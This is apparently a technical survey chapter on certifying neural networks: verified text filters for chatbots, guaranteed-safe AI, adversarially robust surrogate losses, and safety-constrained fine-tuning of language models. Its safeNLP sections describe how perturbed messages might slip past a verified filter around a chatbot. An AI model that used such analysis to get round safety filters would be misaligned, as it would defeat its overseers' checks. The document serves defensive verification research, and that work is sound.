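4. Train a classifier to flag the sentences, using PGD to find points in the boxes that it gets wrong.
5. Run a verifier to prove that the classifier flags every point in a box.

The classifier has 30 inputs, 128 ReLUs and two outputs, which makes 4,226 parameters. The embedding model, Sentence-BERT, has 22 million.

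The box is a convex outer approximation of a set of sentences, and it can be loose. Suppose each vector had only two numbers and three rewordings landed at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The smallest box around them is the square from 0 to 2 on each axis, which also contains (2, 0). If an unrelated sentence landed there, no verifier could certify a classifier that handled it correctly. Casadio and colleagues therefore rotate the axes to follow the directions in which the vectors vary most, which in this example shrinks the box to the line between (0, 0) and (2, 2).

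The tightest convex choice would be the convex hull of the vectors. Casadio and colleagues rule it out because constructing it takes on the order of p^(m/2) steps for p points in m dimensions, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ for 17 points in 30 dimensions. That many steps are needed to find the hull's faces, but a linear program could describe the hull without them, as all weighted averages of the 17 vectors. The practical obstacle is that most leading verifiers are designed to take a box as input.

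### What the proof covers

In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled every safeNLP instance and refuted more than half of them. It refuted each one by finding a vector in the box that the classifier doesn't flag. Such a vector is usually a usable attack when the input is an image, but for text it may not correspond to any sentence. A refuted box therefore doesn't show that anyone could get a message past the filter.

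A proved box has the opposite limitation. The classifier flags everything in it, but the proof doesn't cover Sentence-BERT, which may place an unusual wording outside the box. Nor does it cover the chatbot. In the design that Casadio and colleagues propose, flagged messages go to a tightly controlled rule-based system, so the chatbot's behaviour matters only for messages that the filter lets through. (The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, like most of those discussed earlier.)

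A simpler program could give the same guarantee without a verifier by flagging every message whose vector lies in one of the boxes. There are 3,400 boxes for the questions about machines, so checking a message against all of them takes about 200,000 comparisons, which a computer can do almost instantly. The classifier is still useful because it can also recognize messages outside the boxes. The difficult part of building this filter is choosing boxes that contain the right sentences.

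### How many rewordings the boxes contain

To measure this, Casadio and colleagues generated new rewordings and counted how many landed in at least one box. They compared boxes drawn around rewordings with cubes that extend a fixed distance ε from each original sentence. The table gives results for a classifier without robust training, using the verifier ERAN:

| Task | Set around each sentence | New rewordings inside | Sets certified |
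|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about machines | Cube, ε = 0.005 | 1.95% | 88.67% |
| Questions about machines | Cube, ε = 0.05 | 38.47% | 0% |
| Questions about machines | Box around word-level rewordings | 47.67% | 1.80% |
| Medical queries | Cube, ε = 0.005 | 0.09% | 97.86% |
| Medical queries | Cube, ε = 0.05 | 28.49% | 5.00% |
| Medical queries | Box around rephrased sentences | 28.74% | 50.09% |

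The cubes with the highest certification rate, 97.86%, contain only 10 of 11,209 new rewordings. A reader who compared only the certification rates in the last column would therefore choose the least useful set.

Boxes around rewordings give a better compromise. With the more precise verifier Marabou, the certified share rises to 11.69% for the questions about machines and 61.57% for the medical queries. Training against attacks inside the boxes raises it further, to 45.12% and 82.24%.

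Casadio and colleagues conclude that a set's shape matters as well as its size, partly because the boxes around word-level rewordings have about the same average volume as the larger cubes. This comparison is weak evidence because doubling every side of a 30-dimensional box multiplies its volume by about a billion, so a few large boxes can determine the average. Most of the boxes may be much smaller than the cubes, which would also make them easier to certify.

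The 47.67% measures coverage of computer-generated typing errors and word changes, because the new rewordings came from the same kinds of automatic edits as those used to draw the boxes. Real users may phrase their questions quite differently.

In a later experiment, which included Vicuna's rephrasings, certified boxes contained 21.65% of the rewordings of questions about machines and 70.6% of those of medical queries. But these seem to be the same rewordings that define the boxes. If so, each one lies in its own box by construction, and the result mostly reflects the share of boxes that Marabou certified (21.89% and 73.47%). The share of rewordings contained and the share of boxes certified are similarly close for the other networks.

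The embedding model also makes a large difference. When a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-based model replaced Sentence-BERT, the boxes were much larger, and Marabou certified at most 24.92% of the boxes for medical queries.

### Rewordings with another meaning

A box can also contain sentences that don't belong there. Casadio and colleagues call this an embedding error and tested for it by embedding rewordings of sentences from the opposite class. For the questions about machines, at most 3 of the 3,400 boxes (0.09%) contained such a sentence. For the medical queries, none did.

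The count changes with the classifier, so it appears to include only certified boxes. In the worst case, about 740 boxes were certified, so the error rate among those was closer to 0.4%. This is still low, but the test misses a common type of error. If Vicuna rephrases a question about the chatbot so badly that it becomes a different question, the test still counts the result as a question about the chatbot, and the box contains it by design.

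Two people checked a sample of 290 rewordings. One judged that 20% of Vicuna's rephrasings of questions about machines no longer fitted their label, and the other judged that 24% didn't. One rewording replaced "you" with "it", which turned a question about the chatbot into one about computers in general. The two checkers often disagreed on which labels were wrong, so these percentages are rough. The simple rules caused fewer such errors.

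Casadio and colleagues tried to remove bad rewordings by discarding those whose vectors pointed in a very different direction from the original's. The filter kept 67% of Vicuna's rephrasings of questions about machines, and the share of certified boxes rose from 15.92% to 21.89%. However, the filter relies on the embedding model's measure of similarity, so if the model places two sentences with different meanings close together, the filter will keep the bad rewording.

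The consequences of an embedding error depend on which class the boxes describe. Here they describe messages to flag, so an error gives someone with an ordinary question a standard answer. If they described messages that are safe to pass on, the same error could certify a dangerous message as safe. Casadio and colleagues chose the cautious option, but it can produce more false alarms. Robust training raised the share of questions about machines that the classifier caught from 91.29% to 98.63%, but lowered the share of flagged messages that were really such questions from 95.68% to 84.97%.

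### Choosing the perturbation set

Image certificates depend on a similar choice. All images within a small distance ε of a given image form a convex set that verifiers handle easily, but distance is a poor measure of meaning. Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels leaves the subject the same but changes many pixel values a lot, so the shifted image usually falls outside the set.

A ball can also include inputs that should get a different label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) changed images slightly, but enough that human judges gave them a different label. The changes stayed within the region where certifiably robust models provably keep their prediction, so the certificates were valid but guaranteed wrong answers. This must happen whenever a certified perturbation set contains inputs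 from two classes. Tramèr and colleagues also show that defences against ordinary adversarial examples make models less responsive to changes of this kind.

One alternative is to define the set by a physical change. The MetaRoom benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, tests whether a network still recognizes an indoor object when a robot's camera moves or turns slightly. The camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre, or turns by around 0.00025 degrees.

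Even this set needs a relaxation. As the camera moves along one axis, the image follows a one-dimensional path. The benchmark records the lowest and highest value of each pixel along the path, and the verifier must cover the resulting box, which has 5,376 dimensions. If one pixel brightens while another darkens, the box also contains images in which both are bright, although no camera position produces them. Longer movements make the box larger and the relaxation looser.

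A verifier could instead split a long movement into short ones. If each piece extends 0.00001 metres in each direction from its centre, one centimetre takes 500 pieces. That is feasible along one axis, but covering a cubic centimetre of camera positions the same way would take 125 million.

Another benchmark in the competition uses a learned perturbation set. It joins a network that generates distorted handwritten digits to a classifier, and the verifier checks a small region of the generator's inputs. The proof covers every image the generator produces from that region, including sheared digits that a ball around the original image might miss. Unlike Sentence-BERT, the generator is part of the verified network. Applying the proof to real distortions still requires assuming that the generator's images resemble them.

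The aircraft collision-avoidance networks avoid much of this difficulty because their inputs are physical quantities, so engineers can describe the relevant region directly.

### Certifying the language model itself

Verifying a whole language model would remove the separate embedding step. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) shows how to define a perturbation set at the model's input. Each word is replaced by the convex hull of its synonyms' vectors, and the words vary independently. A ten-word sentence with five options per word has 9,765,625 versions, but 50 vectors are enough to describe a convex set that contains them all. This set covers every combination of the listed synonyms, whereas a safeNLP box is only sure to cover the rewordings that someone generated. The convex set doesn't cover sentences with a different word order, and it includes averages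 of synonym vectors that don't correspond to any word.

The verifier then has to propagate the set through the model. It can do this with zonotopes, which *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) defines as a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. Two activations can share a multiplier, so a zonotope preserves dependence between them that intervals lose. For example, if a = 1 + β and b = 1 − β, where β is the shared multiplier, their sum is exactly 2, but interval bounds only show that it lies between 0 and 4.

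Multiplication breaks this pattern because the product ab is 1 − β², which is no longer linear in β, so the verifier has to enclose it in a new, looser shape. This is why the products in attention layers make verification so difficult, as Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) also note in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*.

Ladner and Althoff report that verifiers do not yet scale to a complete language model of the kind they study. They therefore certify GPT-2 one layer at a time, over the convex hull of the activations that reworded sentences produce at that layer. The certificates apply to a tool for interpreting GPT-2 and don't guarantee the model's answers. GPT-2 is also not very robust. Replacing one word with a synonym changed its predicted next token in 21% of cases, and no sound verifier could certify those predictions as stable.

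*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further and tests GPT-2's next-token predictions end to end. It builds a zonotope from the network's derivatives and uses a safety factor to allow for error. At a radius of 0.002, it certified 54% of 50 test inputs with a safety factor of 1.5, but some certificates were false. The factor had to be raised to 2, which lowered the share to 40%, and 450 checks at that setting on GPT-2 and a smaller model, BERT-tiny, found no false certificates.

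This is useful evidence, but a safety factor that passes a test is not a proof that it is large enough. The results for whole language models are therefore weaker than those for the small networks:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP classifier | 4,226 | Flags every vector in a box | Proof |
| Vision transformers in the 2026 competition | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after small pixel changes | Proof |
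| BERT-tiny | 4.4 million | Same sentiment label near an embedded sentence | Tested safety factor |
| GPT-2, one layer at a time | 124 million in total | Interpretation tool stays close to the layer | Proof for that layer only |
| GPT-2, whole model | 124 million | Same next token near a given input | Tested safety factor |

Current chatbots have billions of parameters. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that formal methods so far apply only to small networks, but predicts that verifying individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. Even then, proving that the next token stays the same would establish only a narrow property, because a chatbot produces hundreds of tokens and an answer with a different first word may be equally good.

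Another option is to bound how often a model produces a harmful answer, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes. In the simplest case, if 3,000 independent answers to a prompt include no harmful ones, we can be 95% confident that the probability of a harmful answer to that prompt is below about 0.1%. Such a bound doesn't require a relaxation of the network, but it covers only the sampled prompts or the distribution they were drawn from, and it requires a reliable way to recognize a harmful answer.

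### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a much more ambitious use of formal guarantees. Critical infrastructure already has to meet strict safety standards. The paper argues that some AI systems may soon be at least as critical to safety, so they should meet standards at least as strict. Above certain levels of risk or capability, developers would have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety.

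A guarantee under this proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

safeNLP has a small version of each part. The boxes serve as the specification, and Sentence-BERT plays a role like that of the world model, because it connects real messages to the vectors in the proof. The verifier settled every instance, while the known errors came from the boxes and the embeddings. Better verification algorithms would not fix those errors.

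The main dispute about the proposal is whether anyone can specify harm formally, and it is easy to argue that no one can for a chatbot. safeNLP's designers only had to define what counts as asking whether one is talking to a machine, yet two annotators often disagreed about individual sentences. Whether medical advice is harmful also depends on who reads it and what they do next. A formal definition would probably need a mathematical model of tokens and changes in meaning, and *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* notes that no adequate one exists yet.

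Developers could train a classifier to recognize harm and use its score as the specification. They might then prove that the chatbot never produces an answer with a high score. But the proof would not rule out harmful answers that the classifier fails to recognize, and training the chatbot to keep the score low could make such answers more common.

A defender of the proposal can answer that a useful guarantee doesn't need a definition of all harm. Engineers already have formal limits for many physical systems. For example, one competition benchmark has networks that predict how to operate a power grid, and the verifier checks whether their worst violations of limits on power flow, generator output and voltage stay within a tolerance. These limits are much easier to write down than a definition of harmful advice.

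The world model can still be wrong, though. The power-grid benchmark varies electricity demand in a way that its designers say does not exactly match physical laws, so a proof about those variations could fail to cover one that occurs in a real grid.

Another approach is to make the specification deliberately broad, so that it forbids some harmless actions along with the harmful ones. This makes the system less useful, as when the filter flagged more ordinary messages after robust training. That may be acceptable for a filter with one narrow task, but a general assistant has so many possible tasks that a specification broad enough to forbid every serious harm might also forbid much of what people want it to do.

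*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that its approach could plausibly provide guarantees at a feasible cost while keeping AI systems competitive. The results for GPT-2 don't yet support this for direct verification of a large language model. Developers can instead place a small verified component around a large unverified one, as Casadio and colleagues suggest, or have the small component check each action before the system carries it out. This avoids having to verify the large model, and works best where the component can measure what matters, such as the voltage in a power grid. A component that screens text has to rely on another model's representation of the text's meaning.

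## Convex losses for training against adversaries

Nearly every classifier in the earlier sections learned by minimizing a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy, which is usually a convex function of the classifier's score. Minimizing a suitable convex surrogate provably leads to the lowest possible error rate when there is no attacker, but this guarantee fails for every convex loss once there is one, unless the data meet certain conditions.

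### Why training does not count errors

With two classes, +1 and −1, a classifier needs only one score s. It predicts +1 if s is positive and −1 if s is negative, and its margin m is the true label times s. The error count is 1 if m is negative and 0 if m is positive. The count is flat on both sides of this jump, so its gradient is zero there and can't guide training. Minimizing the count directly is also NP-hard.

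Training therefore uses a loss φ(m) that falls gradually as the margin grows. Two common choices are the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), and the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), which is cross-entropy for two classes. Both are convex in the score.

A loss is consistent if driving its average toward its minimum also drives the error rate toward its minimum, whatever the data. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) proved the classical result that a convex loss is consistent exactly when it is differentiable at 0 and has a negative slope there. The hinge and logistic losses both meet this condition.

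For example, suppose 80% of the examples with a certain input have the label +1. For a score s between −1 and 1, the average hinge loss is 0.8(1 − s) + 0.2(1 + s) = 1 − 0.6s. This is lowest at s = 1, where the classifier predicts +1 and has an error rate of 20%, the best possible. Predicting −1 would raise the error rate by 60 percentage points and the average loss by at least 0.6. With the hinge loss, the excess error is never larger than the excess loss.

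A loss that is convex in the score doesn't make training a convex problem. For example, a network might multiply its input by a weight w and the result by a weight v. For the input 1 with the label +1, the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give a score of 1 and a hinge loss of 0. Their midpoint (0, 0) gives a score of 0 and a loss of 1, so the loss is not convex in the weights. Consistency describes what minimizing the loss would achieve, but training may fail to find a minimum.

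### Equal labels under attack

In *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) studied linear classifiers whose weight vector has length 1, so an attacker who can move the input by up to γ can change the score by up to γ. The true loss under attack therefore counts an error whenever the margin m ≤ γ, which includes correct predictions with a score within γ of 0.

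Suppose that both labels are equally likely for some input. For any convex loss φ and any score s, the average loss is

½φ(s) + ½φ(−s) ≥ φ(½s − ½s) = φ(0),

so no score does better than 0. The robust error is

- 1 at s = 0, because the margin is 0 for both labels and the attacker can always cause an error;
- ½ at any s above γ, because only the examples with the label −1 are errors.

The convex loss thus reaches its minimum at a score with twice the necessary error. For the logistic loss, the only minimum is at a score of 0. For the hinge loss, all scores between −1 and 1 are minima, so training may happen to find a good one, but its loss is no lower than that of the others in that range.

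Adversarial training, which trains on the worst-case loss, leads to the same problem. For a linear classifier, *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) writes this loss as φ(m − γ), which is again convex in the score.

The logistic loss can fail even when the two labels are not equally common. If a share p of the examples have the label +1, the score that minimizes the loss is ln(p/(1 − p)). With γ = 0.1, this score is too close to 0 whenever p is between about 47.5% and 52.5%. At p = 52%, the robust error is 100%, whereas a score above 0.1 would give 48%.

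### From one input to a whole classifier

The derivation covers a single input. The corresponding property of a loss is calibration. A loss is calibrated if, at each input separately and for any mix of labels, a nearly minimal loss implies a nearly minimal error. Bao and colleagues proved that no convex loss is calibrated for linear classifiers under attack. They also claimed that a calibrated loss would be consistent.

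Awasthi and colleagues showed that this last step is wrong. A linear classifier's scores at different inputs can't be set independently, so training involves a compromise between inputs, and the compromise that minimises a surrogate may differ from the one that minimises the true loss. They proved that without assumptions about the data, no continuous loss that depends only on the margin, convex or not, is consistent for linear classifiers under attack. Bao and colleagues withdrew the claim in a corrigendum, which also fixed their definition of calibration. Their result about convex losses still holds.

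*Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui et al., 2022) proves that no convex loss of the margin is calibrated under attack, even when any function is allowed as a classifier. The failure is therefore not due to the limits of linear models. Calibration is necessary for consistency, so no such loss is consistent in general.

They also object to how the earlier papers treat a score of exactly 0. Those papers count it as an error for both labels, which would make convex losses inconsistent even without an attacker. When both labels are equally likely, a constant score of 0 would minimize the loss but always count as wrong. The usual convention assigns 0 to one of the classes. The derivation above still holds under that convention, because an attacker who can change the score by γ can make a score of 0 positive or negative. But if any function is allowed, a classifier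 may output 0 everywhere, in which case the attacker can't change the score and the robust error is only ½.

A general counterexample therefore needs a score that changes sign. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) gives one in which the labels are equally likely and the attacker can move any input to any other. The score is 1/n at one point and −1/n everywhere else. The attacker can always reach a score of the wrong sign, so the robust error is 1 for every n, while a constant prediction has a robust error of ½. Yet the worst-case loss, φ(−1/n), approaches its minimum as n grows. With the hinge loss, it is 1.01 at n = 100, and the minimum is 1.

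*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) shows that any general guarantee that uses the excess of a convex worst-case loss to bound the excess robust error must allow an excess error of at least ½, which makes the guarantee nearly useless.

### Shifted losses

Frank and Niles-Weed also identified the losses that do work. If any function is allowed as a classifier, a loss is consistent under attack for every data distribution exactly when

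the lowest value of ½φ(s) + ½φ(−s) is less than φ(0).

When the labels are equally likely, the loss's average over them must be lower at some other score than at 0, which is impossible for a convex loss. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^m), is not convex, but it also fails because its average is 0.5 at every score. Shifting it to 1/(1 + e^(m − τ)), with τ above 0, meets the condition. For τ = 1, the average is 0.73 at a score of 0 and approaches 0.5 as the score moves away from 0 in either direction. Meunier and colleagues proved that such shifted losses are calibrated and conjectured that they are consistent. Frank and Niles-Weed later confirmed the conjecture.

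This theorem is compatible with the negative result of Awasthi and colleagues, which concerns only linear classifiers. A real network can represent far more functions than a linear classifier, but not every function, so neither theorem settles what happens when people train a real network.

Shifted losses are also harder to optimize. The shifted sigmoid is almost flat for inputs that the classifier gets badly wrong, so these inputs contribute little to the gradient. For a linear classifier, switching to such a loss makes the training problem nonconvex in the weights. This matters less for a neural network, whose training problem is nonconvex with either loss.

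### Data for which convex losses work

The counterexamples rely on inputs for which both labels are equally likely. Bao and colleagues show that convex losses can be calibrated for linear classifiers if every input has a clearly more likely label. For the hinge loss, any fixed advantage over 50% is enough. For the logistic loss with γ = 0.1, the more likely label needs a probability above about 52.5%.

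*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) covers classifiers that can be any function and inputs that have a probability density. In this setting, a convex loss that is consistent without an attacker stays consistent under attack if and only if the best robust classifier is unique, apart from differences that don't affect its robust error. The classifier is unique in this sense exactly when some optimal attack leaves almost no inputs with equally likely labels.

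Suppose two classes follow bell curves of the same width, centred at 0 and 4. If the attacker can move inputs by 2 or more, it can shift both curves to be centred at 2, so that both labels are equally likely for any input. Convex losses are then inconsistent, but they are consistent if the attacker's limit is below 2. Frank also shows that they are consistent for every limit if the two curves have the same centre and different widths.

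An attack can create equal labels even if the original data have no label noise. This happens in the earlier example of two classes that meet at 1, with inputs spread evenly from 0 to 2 and an attacker who can move them by 0.1. Every threshold from 0.9 to 1.1 has the lowest possible robust error, 10%, so the best classifier is not unique. The worst-case hinge loss barely distinguishes these two classifiers:

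| Score | Robust error | Average worst-case hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 below 1, and +1 above | 10% | 0.200 |
| −1 below 0.9, +0.01 up to 1, −0.01 up to 1.1, and +1 above | 20% | 0.202 |

Replacing 0.01 by ever smaller numbers brings the second loss down to the minimum of 0.2, while the robust error stays at 20%.

If the classes are more than 2ε apart, the attacker can't make them overlap, and every loss that is consistent without an attacker remains consistent. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) adds a rate of convergence. If a classifier with zero robust error exists, the excess robust error is at most the excess worst-case loss divided by φ(0), which is 1 for the hinge loss. If some label noise remains, the bound depends on how far the label probabilities are from 50% after an optimal attack. For the hinge loss, the excess robust error is at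 most about 5 times the excess loss if the more likely label always has a probability of at least 75%, but the factor rises to about 131 at 51%. Frank notes that the constant in this bound may not be the best possible.

The separated case probably applies to image classifiers at small radii, because images of different classes are rarely similar enough for their perturbation sets to overlap. Awasthi and colleagues suggest that unsuitable losses may help explain why robust accuracy is so much lower than standard accuracy. At small radii, the choice of loss is unlikely to be the main reason, at least for networks flexible enough to come close to the best classifier.

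### Experiments with linear classifiers

Bao and colleagues compared losses on two clouds of points, with some labels flipped near the boundary between them. With the hinge loss, 10.4% of the points were within 0.1 of the learned boundary, where a small perturbation can change the prediction. With a shifted ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 and is flat on both sides, 1.2% were. On a similar dataset without flipped labels, the hinge loss came close to the lowest possible robust error, although the data don't meet the low-noise condition. The logistic loss failed on both datasets.

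They also trained linear classifiers to distinguish the digit 0 from each of the other digits in MNIST, with γ = 0.1. These are the averages over the nine pairs:

| Loss | Convex? | Calibrated for γ = 0.1? | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted ramp | no | no | 10.3% |
| Hinge | yes | no | 11.4% |
| Shifted sigmoid | no | yes | 13.0% |
| Logistic | yes | no | 28.6% |

Bao and colleagues conclude that the nonconvex losses do better, but their results give the theory little support. The ramp loss they tested had a shift of 0.5, while their corrected theorem requires a shift between 0.9 and 1.1 for calibration at γ = 0.1. The sigmoid loss is calibrated, but it had a higher robust error than the hinge loss on seven of the nine pairs.

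Awasthi and colleagues built two problems to show that calibration is not enough. In the first, the inputs lie on a circle, and a quarter of the labels in one section are flipped. The best linear classifier has a robust error of 50.00%. Training with the hinge, logistic and ramp losses gave robust errors of 52.57%, 52.58% and 52.63%, and each trained classifier pointed about 37 degrees away from the best direction.

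In the second problem, the classes are slightly more than 2γ apart, and some linear classifier has no robust error. The same three losses and the sigmoid still left robust errors of 7.0% to 7.8%, with the hinge loss doing best. The guarantee for separated classes doesn't apply here because it assumes the classifier can be any function. A steeper ramp loss, whose minimum on these data is also zero, found a classifier with no robust error.

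### The attacker's loss

Adversarial training uses the surrogate loss twice, to choose the attack and to adjust the weights. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) argues that the first use is a mistake. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error count, so lowering it limits the errors. But an attack can raise this bound without causing an error.

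Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can make the classifier produce either of two outputs. In the first, the correct class has a probability of 0.11, one rival has 0.09 and the other eight have 0.10 each, so the prediction is correct and the cross-entropy is 2.21. In the second, the correct class has 0.49 and a rival has 0.51, so the prediction is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy picks the first output and misses the adversarial example.

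Robey and colleagues instead have the attacker minimize the correct class's margin over each rival class and keep the perturbation that gives the lowest margin. If the attacker solves these problems exactly, it finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. The defender still minimizes cross-entropy on the perturbed input. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the attack was about as strong as AutoAttack, a leading but much more complicated method. Training with it gave about the same robustness as standard adversarial training and avoided robust overfitting, in which robustness on test images declines as training continues.

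With only two classes, the change makes no difference, because cross-entropy then depends on a single margin and always rises as that margin falls. Both attackers therefore choose the same perturbation. The defender again minimizes the worst-case logistic loss, so the impossibility result of Meunier and colleagues still applies.

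## Fine-tuning a language model under safety constraints

Developers may fine-tune a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping a minimum level of safety. This problem is convex in the probabilities of the model's responses and has an exact solution. However, developers can change those probabilities only through the model's weights, and the problem is not convex in the weights. Adversarial training has a similar difficulty, since it minimizes losses that are convex in a classifier's score but not in a network's weights.

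### The exact solution

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to fine-tune a language model, uses a reward model that gives each response a helpfulness score r. Constrained fine-tuning adds a second model that gives a safety score g. The developer then tries to

maximize average r − β × divergence from the reference model, subject to average g ≥ b.

The reference model is the language model before this stage of training. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(new probability / reference probability) over the new model's responses. It is 0 if the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities become more different. β sets its weight.

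If the developer could choose the probability of every response directly, the problem would be convex, however many possible responses there are. Any mixture of two valid sets of probabilities is also valid, both average scores are linear in the probabilities, and the divergence is convex.

To solve it, we add λ × (average g − b) to the objective, where λ ≥ 0 is a multiplier for the safety constraint. For a fixed λ, the best distribution p_λ gives each response a probability proportional to

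reference probability × exp((r + λg)/β).

The reason is that for any distribution p, the new objective equals a constant D(λ) minus β times the divergence of p from p_λ. A divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when p equals p_λ. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, write out the constant, which for a single prompt is

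D(λ) = β ln(average of exp((r + λg)/β) over the reference model's responses) − λb.

The dual function D is convex and has only one variable per constraint, so it is easy to minimize. As with the dual of a linear program, every λ ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, here an upper bound on the objective of any distribution that satisfies the constraint. If some distribution exceeds the safety requirement, the lowest bound equals the true optimum. The slope of D at λ is the average safety of p_λ minus b, so if the constraint changes the optimum, D is smallest at the λ for which p_λ just meets the requirement.

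Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, each with a reference probability of 50%, with β = 1. Response A is helpful but unsafe, with r = 1 and g = 0, and response B is the reverse. Without a constraint, B has a probability of 1/(1 + e), or about 27%. An average safety of 0.6 requires B to have a probability of 60%. With the constraint, B's probability is e^λ/(e + e^λ), which reaches 60% when λ = 1 + ln 1.5, or about 1.41.

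| λ | Probability of B | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 1.41 | 60% | 0.38 |
| 2 | 73% | 0.42 |

At λ = 1.41, the average helpfulness is 0.40 and the divergence is 0.02. The objective is therefore 0.38, the same as D, so there is no gap.

### Finding the multiplier before training

Many methods for constrained fine-tuning alternate between updating the language model and updating λ, which takes a lot of computation and can be unstable. Huang and colleagues find λ first and then train the model only once:

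1. Generate many responses with the reference model and score them for helpfulness and safety.
2. Find the λ that minimizes D. This requires no training, because the formula for D involves only the reference model's responses.
3. Fine-tune the model with the combined score r + λg.

The last step is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. The combined scores determine how likely each response is to get that mark.

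They tested the method on a version of Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and calculated λ from 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They then trained eight models and measured the change in the average safety score on test prompts from the same dataset:

| λ | Predicted change | Measured change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
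| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions lie within the measured interval, and in the other two cases the score improved more than predicted. This is good evidence that training can reach the predicted score, but weaker evidence that the responses became safer, because the same safety model produced both the predictions and the measurements. Huang and colleagues also used GPT-4 Turbo as a separate judge, and their method got the best safety ratings of those they compared at any given level of helpfulness.

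Training took about 15 hours per model on a single graphics card. About 600 prompts were enough to calculate λ, but each prompt needed a large sample of responses. With β = 0.1, as in these experiments, one extra point of combined score multiplies a response's probability relative to the reference model by e^10, or about 22,000. The estimate for each prompt therefore depends on the few highest-scoring responses in the sample. That probably explains why samples of fewer than 100 responses per prompt tended to give a λ that was too high, especially for strict requirements.

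A second version of the method replaces the separate scoring models with two language models, one trained only for helpfulness and the other only for safety. It recovers scores from their probabilities by inverting the formula for p_λ. This version did slightly worse, which Huang and colleagues attribute to imperfect training of the two models.

### When the network cannot follow the solution

The convex problem includes every distribution that a network can represent, so it is a relaxation of the real problem. But developers use it as a substitute for the real problem. They take λ from the convex problem and use it to train a network, which may then violate the constraint.

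Suppose a network could give response B a probability of only 27%, 50% or 75%. With λ = 1.41, the combined score minus the divergence is 1.00, 1.20 and 1.17 for these options, so even perfect training would settle on 50%. The average safety would then be 0.5, below the required 0.6.

A developer who measures this shortfall can raise λ and train again. Once λ exceeds about 1.52, training produces 75% and the constraint holds. But average safety is then higher than necessary, and a rule that lowers λ whenever this happens will eventually return the model to 50%. No value of λ produces 60%. Real networks are much more flexible than this for any one prompt, but the same weights determine the responses to every prompt.

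*Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) proposes a method that repeatedly adjusts λ in this way, and bounds the error that arises because the network cannot represent every distribution. If every distribution is within ν of one that the network can represent, the objective and the average safety differ from those of the exact solution by at most order √ν.

The square root comes from the shape of D. If we take the maximum only over distributions that the network can represent, the curve lies below D by at most a constant times ν. But D is bowl-shaped near its minimum, so a small change in height can move the minimum much further sideways. On the parabola λ², for example, a point 0.01 above the minimum is 0.1 to the side of it. The λ that the method finds and the resulting average scores can therefore be off by an amount of order √ν. Halving this bound requires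 a network for which ν is a quarter as large.

The bound assumes that some distribution satisfies the constraints with room to spare, and that the constraints are independent enough that the bowl isn't flat in any direction. The main theorems also assume that training finds the best weights for each λ, although the training problem is nonconvex. An appendix replaces this assumption with an extra term for training error. The bound describes how the error shrinks as networks become more flexible, but it doesn't certify any particular model, because both ν and the training error would be very hard to measure for a real language model.

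The paper's experiments also compare repeated adjustment with the one-shot method of Huang and colleagues. The one-shot method did badly at low targets, reaching a safety score of only 0.35 when the target was 3. Huang and colleagues had measured an improvement of 2.49 to 3.07 when the predicted improvement was 2.82, so the method is probably sensitive to details of the implementation. At a target of 9, the one-shot method came closer than repeated adjustment, contrary to the paper's text. The paper reports identical results for repeated adjustment at targets of 3 and 4, so one of them may be a mistake.

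### Training that settles down

Repeated adjustment can also make λ and the weights circle around the solution. Their average over time may then be close to the solution while the last model, which is the one developers deploy, is not. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this with optimistic updates, which use a prediction of the next change. It proves that the last model approaches the solution even with several safety constraints, up to a gap that depends on the approximation error.

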